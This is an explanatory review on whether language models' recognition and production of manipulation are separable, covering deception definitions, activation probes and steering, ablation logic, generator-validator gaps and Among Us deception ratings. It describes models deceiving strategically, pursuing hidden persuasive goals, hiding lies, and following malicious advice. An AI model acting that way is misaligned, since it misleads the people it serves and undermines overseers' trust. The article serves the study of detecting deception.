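# Are recognizing manipulation and producing manipulation separable capabilities in language models?

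## What would it mean for the two abilities to be separable?

Large language models can recognize when a message manipulates its reader by deceiving them, pressuring them or playing on a weakness, and they can often write such messages when asked. Recognition and production are separable to the extent that one can differ between models, or change under some intervention, while the other stays the same. Developers would like models that can spot scams but cannot write them, and whether they can have such models depends on how separable the two abilities are.

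Suppose an online shop sends a customer this message: "The sofa is yours at this price until midnight. Tomorrow it goes back up." In fact the price will be the same tomorrow. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) lists the false deadline among the practices that are unfair in all circumstances, since it pushes customers to decide on the spot and takes away the time they need for an informed choice. A language model could do at least five things with the message:

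- label it, by answering "yes" when someone asks whether it is manipulative;
- explain it, by pointing to the deadline and describing how it works on the customer;
- write it, for a shop that wants faster sales;
- resist it, when the model itself is doing the shopping;
- notice having written it, on rereading its own side of a conversation.

Labelling, explaining and noticing are forms of recognition, and writing is production. Resisting belongs with neither, and a model can be good at labelling and bad at resisting. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six recent models the job of finding a safe download among websites with real malware, picking the best deal from listings that included a real scam, or choosing a code change that closes a security hole. Another model sent them advice. When the researchers told this adviser to mislead, success rates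 fell by 40.6 percentage points on average. Yet when they asked the models to rate the advised action, from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), the average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models could tell bad advice from good and often followed the bad advice anyway, which Robinson and colleagues put down to naive trust. (These are averages, so a model may still have misjudged the very cases that caught it out.)

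### Lies, pressure and honest persuasion

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines influence as any way of changing what someone believes or does. Persuasion is influence that works through the person's own thinking and that they could in principle resist. Much of it is legitimate. A shop that tells a customer the price of a sofa will go up at midnight is giving them a good reason to hurry if that is true, but the same words are manipulative if the shop invented the deadline. A model can't tell which from the text alone, so to label the message correctly it must know something about the shop or guess.

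The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies when he sends his interrogators to the cemetery to look for a comrade he believes is elsewhere, even though the comrade happens to be there. People can also deceive without lying. In another of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A detector that looks only for false statements would miss Mary's deception.

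Jones and Bergen treat deception, the causing of false beliefs, as one kind of manipulation. Other kinds involve no false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, guilt trips, nagging and threats to withdraw a friendship among common manipulative tactics. It sorts most theories of manipulation by whether they centre on bypassing reason, on trickery or on pressure, and each of these has trouble with some of the tactics. An account of manipulation as hidden influence misses nagging, for example, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager wants. European law makes a similar distinction. It classes the false deadline as a misleading practice, and its separate list of aggressive practices includes telling customers that the seller's job is at risk unless they buy, whether or not this is true.

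Experiments on language models need a definition broad enough to cover all of this. Manipulation here means influencing someone by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or pressuring them, in a way that bypasses their own judgement. Threats are a borderline case, because philosophers usually classify serious threats as coercion, which removes a person's acceptable options without interfering with their reasoning. It still makes sense to include them, because a model can recognize or write "pay by Friday or your employer gets the photos" just as it can a false deadline, and the safety question is the same.

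### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Many of these definitions mention what the speaker believes or intends, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises this problem for accounts of manipulation as intentional trickery, which work well when a fraudster uses a model as a tool but badly when the manipulative influence comes from the model itself.

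Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, avoids the dispute by defining deception and manipulation only by their effects. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about some question away from those the listener would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant public information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it does the same to the listener's choice. Customers who knew tomorrow's price and had a day to think would probably wait, so a message that makes them buy tonight against that judgment is manipulative. True statements can also be deceptive, such as a politician's remark that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that raises everybody's. Tarsney leaves mental states out of the definitions because a system that can talk voters into backing an authoritarian is dangerous whatever goes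 on inside it.

Under a definition this simple, honest mistakes can count as deception. A model that hallucinates a deadline misleads the customer as much as one that "knows" the real deadline. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioural definitions miss strategic deception and give little help to anyone looking for deception inside a model. Berger instead requires internal states that play the roles of belief and desire in guiding behaviour, however simple those states are. Under this definition, a system strategically deceives people when it makes them believe something false, has a belief-like state that it is false, and acts because of a desire-like state that they should believe it.

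Tarsney's definition works well for scoring finished text. An experiment that looks for an internal signal of deception needs a definition closer to Berger's, because we have no reason to expect that signal in a model that got the deadline wrong by accident. Jones and Bergen offer a practical compromise. They call deception strategic when a system could give the true answer but gives a false one where its instructions or rewards favour doing so. Researchers can check this by asking the same question again without the incentive.

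### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is how often it does so unprompted. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, treats skill at deceiving and inclination to deceive as separate dimensions on which models differ. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, observe that models with better reasoning are better at deceiving on request, and ask whether they also deceive more unprompted. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also distinguishes the two, requiring developers always to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and to consider propensities as well as capabilities.

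The gap can be large. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, counted how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used any of eight manipulative cues, false urgency among them, in conversations with people about public policy. When its instructions were to use such cues in pursuit of a hidden goal, 30.3% of its replies contained one. With the hidden goal alone, and an instruction not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. The lower figure is nearer to a propensity, although a model with a hidden goal to push is hardly unprompted. Neither figure measures skill, since the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. (A language model did the counting, after the researchers had tested it against human annotations, so this measurement of production itself leans on a model's recognition.)

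Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. A model that declines to write the sofa message may still be able to write it. Robinson and colleagues noticed that some models refused certain tasks, as Grok 4.5 did with the hunt for a safe download, unless the researchers presented the task as a game, which taught the models nothing new. A model that refuses to label an abusive message may likewise be able to label it, so scoring the refusal as a wrong answer can underestimate recognition. A refusal doesn't show that the model recognized manipulation either, since it may have reacted to the word "scam" in the request. Training that makes a model refuse more often can therefore seem to have removed an ability when it has only changed the propensity.

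### How one set of weights reads and writes

Most current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, which are networks that predict the next piece of text. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists, called activations, pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the lists. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

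The model labels the sofa message by processing it along with the question and answering with whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable. It writes the message by picking a probable token, adding it to the text, and repeating these steps on the longer text. The same weights therefore process the model's own words and a customer's. The two abilities could still be separable, because labeling and writing could rely mostly on different parts of the network.

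Researchers look for those parts by recording activations. Let h be the activation list at the last token of a message. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from h, typically with the formula

score = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on messages with known labels and then checks the scores on new ones. The list w also defines a direction in the space of all possible activations: the further h lies along it, the more manipulative the message, by the probe's reckoning. A simpler way to get a direction v is to take the average activation over manipulative messages and subtract the average over honest ones.

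Steering changes the model's activations along the direction while the model writes. The researcher replaces h with h + αv at some layer, where a positive α pushes towards manipulation and a negative α pushes away from it. To remove the direction completely, the researcher scales v to length one and replaces h with h − (h·v)v. If the writing then becomes less manipulative but stays fluent and on topic, the direction plays some part in production. A probe alone cannot show this, because the activations may contain information that the later layers never use.

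Papers usually report how well a probe works as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random manipulative message above a random honest one. Say a probe gives three manipulative messages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs, and the manipulative message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with a perfect AUROC will still raise false alarms if its threshold is too low.

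### Four tests of separability

The easiest test is to score many models on recognition and production and see whether the scores correlate. Games such as Werewolf, where some players must lie and the rest must catch them, yield both scores at once. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports a result of this kind for two related abilities, persuading and resisting persuasion. The models that persuaded best, such as Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3, were among the easiest to persuade, while DeepSeek-R1 was hard to persuade and only middling as a persuader. However, a third factor, such as general capability, could produce a correlation even if recognition and production rely on separate mechanisms, because more capable models tend to be better at most things.

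A weak correlation can be just as hard to interpret. Robinson and colleagues report r = 0.28 between success without advice and success under malicious advice, over 18 combinations of model and task, and conclude that task performance and resistance are largely dissociable. But with so few data points, the standard 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to almost 0.7, which is consistent with a fairly strong correlation. Comparisons between models are most useful when they find a counterexample. One model that recognizes manipulation well but writes it badly, even when it tries, is enough to show that good recognition does not guarantee good production.

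To test for shared internal representations, a researcher trains a probe on a model's activations while it reads other people's manipulative messages, then applies the probe unchanged while the same model writes its own. A high AUROC means that something carries over, but it may not be manipulation. *Rift* (2026) reports an internal measure that separated lies of a model's own invention from true answers with an AUROC of 1.0. The measure rose further when the prompt also told the model to hide the lie, but *Rift* cautions that this prompt was longer, which could account for the rise. Tone and topic can mislead a probe in the same way. If the probe fails to carry over, the model may still have one concept of manipulation that takes a different form in each context. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that nobody yet knows how to get from a variable in the network's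 computation to the claim that the system is strategically deceiving someone, a gap that better probes alone would not close.

Researchers can also test separability by training a model further on one ability and measuring the other. They can train it only to label manipulation and see whether its writing changes, or train it only to write manipulation and see whether its labelling improves. If the untrained ability changes, the two probably share something that the training altered. However, training rarely isolates one ability completely. A model trained to write false deadlines also processes many of them as input, so its labelling may improve from exposure alone. A model trained to label scams may start refusing to write them, even if it is still just as able to. And if the untrained ability doesn't change, the training may have been too light to alter more than surface habits.

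The most direct test is to disable part of the model and check which abilities it loses. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) contrasts probes, which detect lies after the model has written them, with causal methods such as ablation, which switches off a component. Pruning similarly sets individual weights to zero. If the model can no longer write manipulation but can still label it, then writing it depended on the disabled part in a way that labelling it did not, at least on that test.

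### Why damage in one direction is weak evidence

Imagine a model that labels 90% of messages correctly and writes manipulative messages of which 90% pass as convincing. After some pruning (intervention A, with invented scores here) it can still label and can hardly write:

| | Labelling | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| After intervention A | 88% | 40% |
| After intervention B | 52% | 89% |

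A is equally consistent with both tasks drawing on a single resource, perhaps the model's general grasp of how people react to pressure, so it does not show that the researchers have found the part of the network that produces manipulation. Suppose labelling needs 30% of that resource, while writing needs 80% because it takes dozens of good choices in a row. Damage that leaves 50% will then ruin the writing but not the labelling, even though the model never had two separate abilities. A yes-or-no question makes this pattern more likely, because guessing gets half the answers right and a model that reacts only to the word "midnight" may do better.

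If intervention B ruins labelling and leaves writing intact, the difference between the tasks can't just be that one is harder. With a single shared resource, damage would have to push it below 30% to break labelling, and writing would already have failed by then. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation, and use it to argue from brain injuries that two mental functions are separate. The two abilities can still share much of the network, as long as each depends on some part that the other can do without.

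Even a double dissociation can be an artefact, if A merely makes the model refuse to write or B makes it answer "no" to everything. Researchers with only a one-way result can strengthen it by making the labelling harder, using polite messages whose label depends on the context, so that partial damage would show up. They can also check that the model still writes honest sales messages of the same length, in case A has damaged its writing in general.

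### Toxic text as a stand-in

The experiments that delete weights or steer activations often use toxic text, such as insults and slurs, or harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime. These only partly overlap with manipulation, so much of the causal evidence is about something else. For example, the sofa message contains no rude words, and charm, the first tactic on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list, is meant to be pleasant.

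Testing on toxic text or harmful requests instead of manipulation could well bias the results. A model can often spot toxicity from single words, so its ability to label toxic text may survive damage that would ruin its ability to label false deadlines. Recognition would then look more separable from production than it is for manipulation. Writing a good false deadline also requires some idea of what the reader believes, which writing an insult does not. With harmful requests, an intervention may change the model's willingness to comply without changing its skill. A clean result on toxic text is a good reason to repeat the experiment with false deadlines and guilt trips, where the result might be different.

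## Why might one expect the two abilities to go together, or to come apart?

Language models learn by predicting text, and manipulators wrote some of that text. A model that predicts scam emails well has learned much of what it needs to write them. The same knowledge yields a detector through Bayes' rule, and this overlap is the main reason to expect recognition and production to go together.

Let M mean that a manipulator wrote a text t, and H that an honest person did. Then

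P(M | t) / P(H | t) = [P(t | M) / P(t | H)] × [P(M) / P(H)].

Suppose one sales message in ten comes from a manipulator, so the odds before reading are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a model gives a particular message four times as much probability when it imitates manipulators as when it imitates honest sellers. The odds that the message comes from a manipulator become 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. That is about three times the original 10%, but the message is still more likely to be honest.

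The factor of four can build up from small differences, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a manipulator is about 7% more likely to produce each of 20 tokens, the combined factor is roughly 4. Another 20 such tokens raise the factor to 16 and the probability of manipulation to 64%.

Researchers can do this calculation from outside the model. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) sorts texts by asking how probable a language model finds each text given each label, instead of asking for the label directly. But the model also has a reason to do something similar by itself. Halfway through a message, the best prediction of the next token is a weighted average:

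P(next | so far) = P(M | so far) × P(next | M, so far) + P(H | so far) × P(next | H, so far).

A perfect predictor would weight what a manipulator and an honest writer would each say next by how likely each is to have written the message so far. It would therefore behave as if it were constantly estimating whether a manipulator is writing, which is what a detector does. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar mechanism for truthfulness, in which models group writers who share features into "personas" and use these to tell true statements from false ones. If that is right, a single internal variable could be used both to recognize manipulation and to produce it.

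One can also turn a detector into a writer by generating many drafts and keeping the one it scores as most manipulative. This works less well because some of the drafts must already be good. If only one draft in a thousand would fool a reader, finding one takes about a thousand drafts.

Even a perfect inversion can't always identify manipulation from the text. Honest shops send the sofa message too, so its ratio is close to 1 and the probability of manipulation stays near 10%. Skilled manipulators imitate honest sellers, and the better they do it, the closer the ratio gets to 1. A model that has learned to write like the best of them may therefore be very good at manipulation but unable to recognize it from the text alone.

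### Why a model may not do the inversion

A model can judge whether a message is manipulative without comparing how likely a manipulative writer and an honest writer would be to produce it. It may instead rely on associations between words like "midnight" and the label "scam", learned from articles about scams. Models learn to label scams from these articles and to write scams from the scams themselves, and a model could have seen many examples of one and few of the other.

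*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models use their own probabilities to answer questions about grammar. The researchers used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence each of 21 open models assigned a higher probability, and also asked the model which was better. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge models use to judge sentences is real but distinct from the knowledge they use to produce them.

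Whether a model does better when tested by its probabilities or by its answers depends on the model and the task. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where emphasis belongs in a sentence, as in "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt" when she bought a red one. Small models did better by their probabilities, while several larger ones did far better by their answers. Pasternak attributes the larger models' result to models rarely using emphasis unprompted, so that their probabilities partly reflect style. Similarly, a model trained to be polite could give every threat a low probability and still identify threats correctly when asked.

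Another example comes from *Know Thyself?* (2025), in which models guessed which of ten models had written a text and did about as well as chance. When the question was simply whether they had written it themselves, most of them hardly ever answered "yes". While reading its own text, a network computes exactly the probabilities that would give the author away, and the models seem to have made little use of them. (Naming one of the other nine would also require knowing how those write.)

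Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out what the relation between judging and writing would be in an ideal agent. Let V be the probability the agent assigns to an answer being correct, G the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and G′ the probability that it gives it when asked for an incorrect one. The agent never knowingly gives the wrong kind of answer. So G = V × g, where g is how often it picks this answer, on average, when it believes the answer correct. Likewise G′ = (1 − V) × g′, where g′ is how often it picks the answer when it believes it incorrect. Dividing one by the other gives

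V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × (g′ / g).

If the answer is equally common either way, g′/g is 1, and the ratio G/G′ gives the agent's judgement. G alone doesn't, because it depends on how common the answer is as well as how correct it is. "Myocardial infarction" is as correct as "heart attack" but much rarer, and dividing by G′ cancels the effect of that rarity. If we replace "correct" with "manipulative" and "incorrect" with "honest", the formula describes an agent whose recognition of manipulation is tied to its production of it.

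Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not such agents, and they use the formula as a training target. A model has no single consistent set of beliefs about which answers are correct. G′ is also hard to measure because developers seldom train models to give wrong answers on request.

Refusals distort G in the same way for manipulation. If safety training makes the model refuse 99% of requests for a manipulative message, and this cuts the probability of every such message by a factor of 100, the ratio of 4 in the earlier example becomes 0.04. The probability of manipulation then falls from 31% to 0.4%, even though the model contains as much information about manipulators as before. The ranking of messages would not change if the training cut all their probabilities by the same factor, so a researcher who inverts a safety-trained model should trust the AUROC more than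 the percentages.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The generator-validator gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. Researchers have found gaps in both directions. None of the experiments that follow tested manipulation, so they apply to it only by analogy.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) made the best-known case that language models can be better at producing text than at understanding it. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response, and in another it picked the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on 7 both did. Performance on the two versions was also less closely linked in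 GPT-4 than in people. The models had the most trouble picking the right response when the other options were only subtly wrong. On one summarization dataset, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were close to the right one.

In another test, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then said the friends had sketched only one design. The proposed explanation is that training rewards models for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only when it helps them reproduce text.

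The scores are out of date, and the human side of the question-answering test was partly an assumption, since nobody asked people to write texts and then questioned them about what they had written. The models were worse than people at picking and better than people at writing, but this doesn't mean that they were worse at picking than at writing. The results still suggest that human intuition about the link between the two abilities may be a poor guide to models.

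More recent models still misjudge their own work. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models produced an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. Incoherence scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, where 1 is the score for random answers. Random answers would disagree with the original half the time, so a score of 0.64 means the model contradicted itself in 32% of cases.

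Other results suggest that models are better at judging answers than producing them. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models of increasing strength 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model then judged the others' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judging improved faster than answering as the models got stronger. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of the answers correctly.

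The two percentages are not really comparable, because a judge can score very well on questions this hard by rejecting every answer. In a set of 500 answers that Nie and colleagues used to compare judging methods, about 13% were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored 87%. It is more informative to look at right and wrong answers separately. By their figures, o3 with a plain prompt accepted 78% of the right answers and about 45% of the wrong ones. The weaker o3-mini accepted nearly all of both, 97% and about 87%. Averaging the accuracy on right and wrong answers gives 67% for o3 and 55% for o3-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging improved with capability but remained far from reliable.

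Models that were good at answering questions were not always good at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than o3 at answering questions but worse at judging with a plain prompt. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between answering and judging. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when models used their own answers to guide their judgements. Two abilities that are only weakly related by default may become more closely related when the prompt makes the model use one for the other.

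Training can also create a gap between recognition and production without changing the network's design. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined slowly and levelled off higher. Weakening memory alone would explain both declines, since picking out a name requires less memory than recalling it. The result therefore does not show that recognition and production are separate abilities.

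When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new version but confirmed both versions as true. So recognition can also lag behind production. A model might switch from writing an outdated scam to writing its successor while its judgments of both scams stay the same.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps in facts from gaps in computation, where checking a solution may take far less work than finding it, and gaps in taste, where people recognize great prose they could never write. Recognizing manipulation involves more than one of these. A warning that a sofa's price will rise can be checked against the facts, but whether a message is a guilt trip or a fair complaint is closer to a matter of taste and has no answer key. A good manipulator also writes so that the reader won't notice, whereas a wrong exam answer is usually an honest mistake. A model may therefore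 improve more at catching mistakes than at catching manipulation.

### Good liars and good lie detectors

Studies of people have tested whether those who are better at deceiving are also better at detecting deception. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) had 51 adults, nearly all in groups of five, play a game called the Deceptive Interaction Task. The players first filled in a survey of their opinions. In each round, one player drew a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then argued for a real or pretended opinion for about 20 seconds while the others judged whether it was a lie. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

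The researchers scored both roles with a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies),

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A judge who calls everything a lie gets a d′ of zero, so suspicion alone earns nothing. A speaker's d′ comes from the other players' verdicts, and a low one means that they could not tell the speaker's lies from the truth. The two scores correlated at r = −0.348, which is negative because good liars have low scores as speakers. In other words, better liars were better lie detectors. Neither skill was related to IQ or empathy.

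The correlation is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation. With 51 people, the 95% interval for its size runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.57. The same laboratory repeated the experiment with 75 adults in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015), by Wright, Berry and colleagues, and found a stronger correlation of −0.471. Two earlier studies, by DePaulo and Rosenthal and by Manstead, Wagner and MacDonald, had found no link, possibly because neither let liars and judges interact.

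Lie detection may also not be a stable skill. Players in the first experiment judged 54.1% of statements correctly, and those in the second 51.5%, which is no better than chance. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) found that individual judges' scores were too unreliable to measure a personal skill, while some speakers were consistently easier to catch than others. Unreliable scores limit the correlations one should expect. If the reliabilities were 0.2 for judges and 0.8 for speakers (invented figures), even perfectly linked skills would correlate at only √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The 2015 result is higher, so either the live game measures judging more reliably or chance inflated the correlation.

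Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that practice gives people an implicit model of how deception works, which they use both to shape their own behaviour and to interpret other people's. This is the Bayes argument applied to people. It doesn't necessarily apply to a language model, which learns from text that others wrote and, at least in its initial training, gets no feedback on whether anyone believed its lies.

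Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Both tried to change how an automated lie detector classified written accounts. People made true accounts look like lies in 52.2% of attempts and the model in 4.2%, although the model was better than people at making false accounts look true. People changed the cues in their writing as theories of deception predict, for example by adding detail to seem truthful and removing it to seem deceptive. The model's writing shifted towards the signs of truth whatever the goal. Earlier research had found that people often name the wrong cues when asked, so they seem to have practical knowledge of deception that they cannot put into words.

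Pfründer and colleagues take this to mean that the model lacks a representation of what lies look like. If so, it can produce convincing text without the knowledge that a good detector would need, and the Bayes argument fails at its first step. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could spot lies. Safety training may have left the model with a tendency to sound honest that a short prompt didn't overcome, so it could still have that knowledge. The results also come from a single classifier, which may have quirks that people's writing happened to trigger.

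### What a single next-token distribution implies

Brain injuries can take away a person's ability to read but not to write, or the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to test for the same separation in small language models and concluded that it can't be done with scores taken from the model's output, because both abilities come from the same distribution over next tokens.

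Suppose a model reads "Tomorrow the price goes back" and the correct next token is "up". The model counts as having learned to write the word if greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, produces "up". It counts as comprehending the word if it gives "up" a higher probability than one chosen competitor, such as "down". A model that meets the first standard must also meet the second, because greedy decoding produces "up" only when no other token, including "down", is more probable.

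If a model writes its most probable word, it must prefer that word to any alternative, but it can prefer one word to another without writing either. With probabilities of 0.3 for "to", 0.2 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", it prefers "up" to "down" but writes "to". A test that measures reading by preference and writing by output can therefore find models that pass the reading part and fail the writing part, but never the opposite, so it cannot show a double dissociation whatever the model is like inside.

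The guarantee does not hold for phrases of several tokens. Greedy decoding might choose a first token with probability 0.5 over one with 0.4, even though the best continuation has probability 0.3 after the chosen token and 0.9 after the other. The model then writes a phrase with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 but ranks the rival phrase higher, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Saldaña Ulloa found that only one of the 50 test items in a set built for this sort of comparison allowed it to be made fairly.

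Disabling parts of the network and measuring the damage to each ability had another problem, because the two scores shared a term. Let *a* be the log-probability of the target word, *b* that of the competitor and *c* that of the model's top choice. The reading score was *a* − *b* and the writing score was *a* − *c*. Anything that lowers *a* lowers both scores, even if it doesn't affect any mechanism that reading and writing share. Damage to the two scores correlated at 0.22 to 0.48 in the three models tested, but changes in *a* alone accounted for 96% of the variation in writing damage and 57% in reading damage. With *a* removed from the calculation, the correlation fell to a marginal 0.13.

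Saldaña Ulloa's proof applies only when the reading and writing scores come from the same prediction about the same word, though Saldaña Ulloa concludes more broadly that no pair of output scores can isolate reading from writing in a model of this kind. Most tests of manipulation use different inputs for the two scores. They measure recognition as the probability of "yes" after a message and a question, and production as the probability of a whole message after a request. No theorem rules out a model that writes a perfect false deadline and then answers "no" when asked whether that deadline is manipulative. Models contradict themselves in a similar way over slant rhymes. Saldaña Ulloa also leaves open whether longer texts, scored against a reference, could reveal a real dissociation.

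Tests of manipulation can still have the problem of shared terms. Suppose a study measures production by the probability a model assigns to a fixed set of scam messages, and recognition by how strongly it favors those same messages when asked for an example of a scam. An intervention that only made a word in those messages, such as "midnight", less probable would lower both scores and look like evidence of a shared mechanism. Similarly, a model that grades its own manipulative writing will score low on production if its recognition is poor. It is safer to measure recognition on messages from other writers and to have people, or a different model, judge what the model writes.

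## Are models that lie better also better at catching lies?

Social deduction games let researchers measure lying and lie detection in one setting. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and pose as townspeople, while everyone else tries to identify them and vote them out. A researcher can put a language model on the hostile team in one game and among the townspeople in the next, then compare its win rates in the two roles. The rules determine who has a reason to lie, so nobody needs to label the conversations by hand. The opponents also improve as models do, so the game doesn't become too easy the way a fixed set of lies would.

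However, winning at Werewolf takes other skills too. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which announces a public Werewolf contest for models, lists communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity among the skills the game tests. A win rate is therefore an indirect measure of lying or of catching lies. It also measures the capability to deceive rather than the propensity, because the hostile players can hardly win without deceiving someone.

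### Deception and detection ratings in Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a text version of the video game of the same name. Five players are crewmates on a spaceship and two are impostors. The crewmates do tasks in different rooms, such as fixing the wiring, while the impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or eject both impostors, and the impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or survive for 50 steps. The models received the rules but no advice on how to deceive.

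Each model had two ratings of the kind used in chess, called Elo ratings. Its deception rating depended on its results as an impostor and its detection rating on its results as a crewmate. Both started at 1,500. Before a game, the expected chance that an impostor with rating R wins against crewmates with an average rating of C is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's new rating is

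R′ = R + 32 × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose an impostor rated 1,600 plays against crewmates who average 1,500. Then E = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. A win adds 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, while a loss costs 20.5, because the impostor was the favourite.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with players drawn at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the others. Smaller models and models without this training detected deception about as well as the others. Newer models had higher deception ratings than older ones, but not higher detection ratings. In 400 further games between two open models, the larger Llama 3.3 won more often as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4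 won more often as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress at the frontier has improved deception but not detection.

### Would a better detector get a better rating?

The scoring could have produced part of this asymmetry. A player makes up half of the impostor team but only a fifth of the crew. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its players, and one model is 200 points stronger than the others in both roles. It would add 100 points to an impostor team's strength and 40 to a crew's. Ratings settle where expected results match actual ones, so its deception rating would end up about 100 points above the others' and its detection rating about 40 above. The model would seem much better at lying even though it was equally good at both.

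Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plot the two ratings against each other and draw a line with a slope of 1 through the averages. Most reasoning models are on the deception side of this line. If detection ratings are compressed as in the example, any model that was strong in both roles would be there too. Compression would shrink an improvement in detection without removing it, but a small improvement is easy to miss among 18 models. (Each model played more often as a crewmate, which makes up for some of the lost precision.)

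Crewmates can also win without catching anyone, by finishing their tasks, so a model that does them quickly will get a high detection rating. Phi-4's success as a crewmate may reflect only this speed. Similarly, an impostor may win because it kills efficiently in empty rooms and rarely has to explain itself.

Further games suggest that lying can matter little to who wins. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role, and used Google's Gemini to classify what the players said. Of the deceptive statements, 91% were equivocation, such as a player saying it had been near the storage room but hadn't really seen what happened. Only 2% were outright falsehoods. No form of deception predicted which side won, but the number of impostors had a large effect. These results come from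 a single, fairly weak model, and a stronger one may benefit more from lying. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a rating based on wins mainly measures deception.

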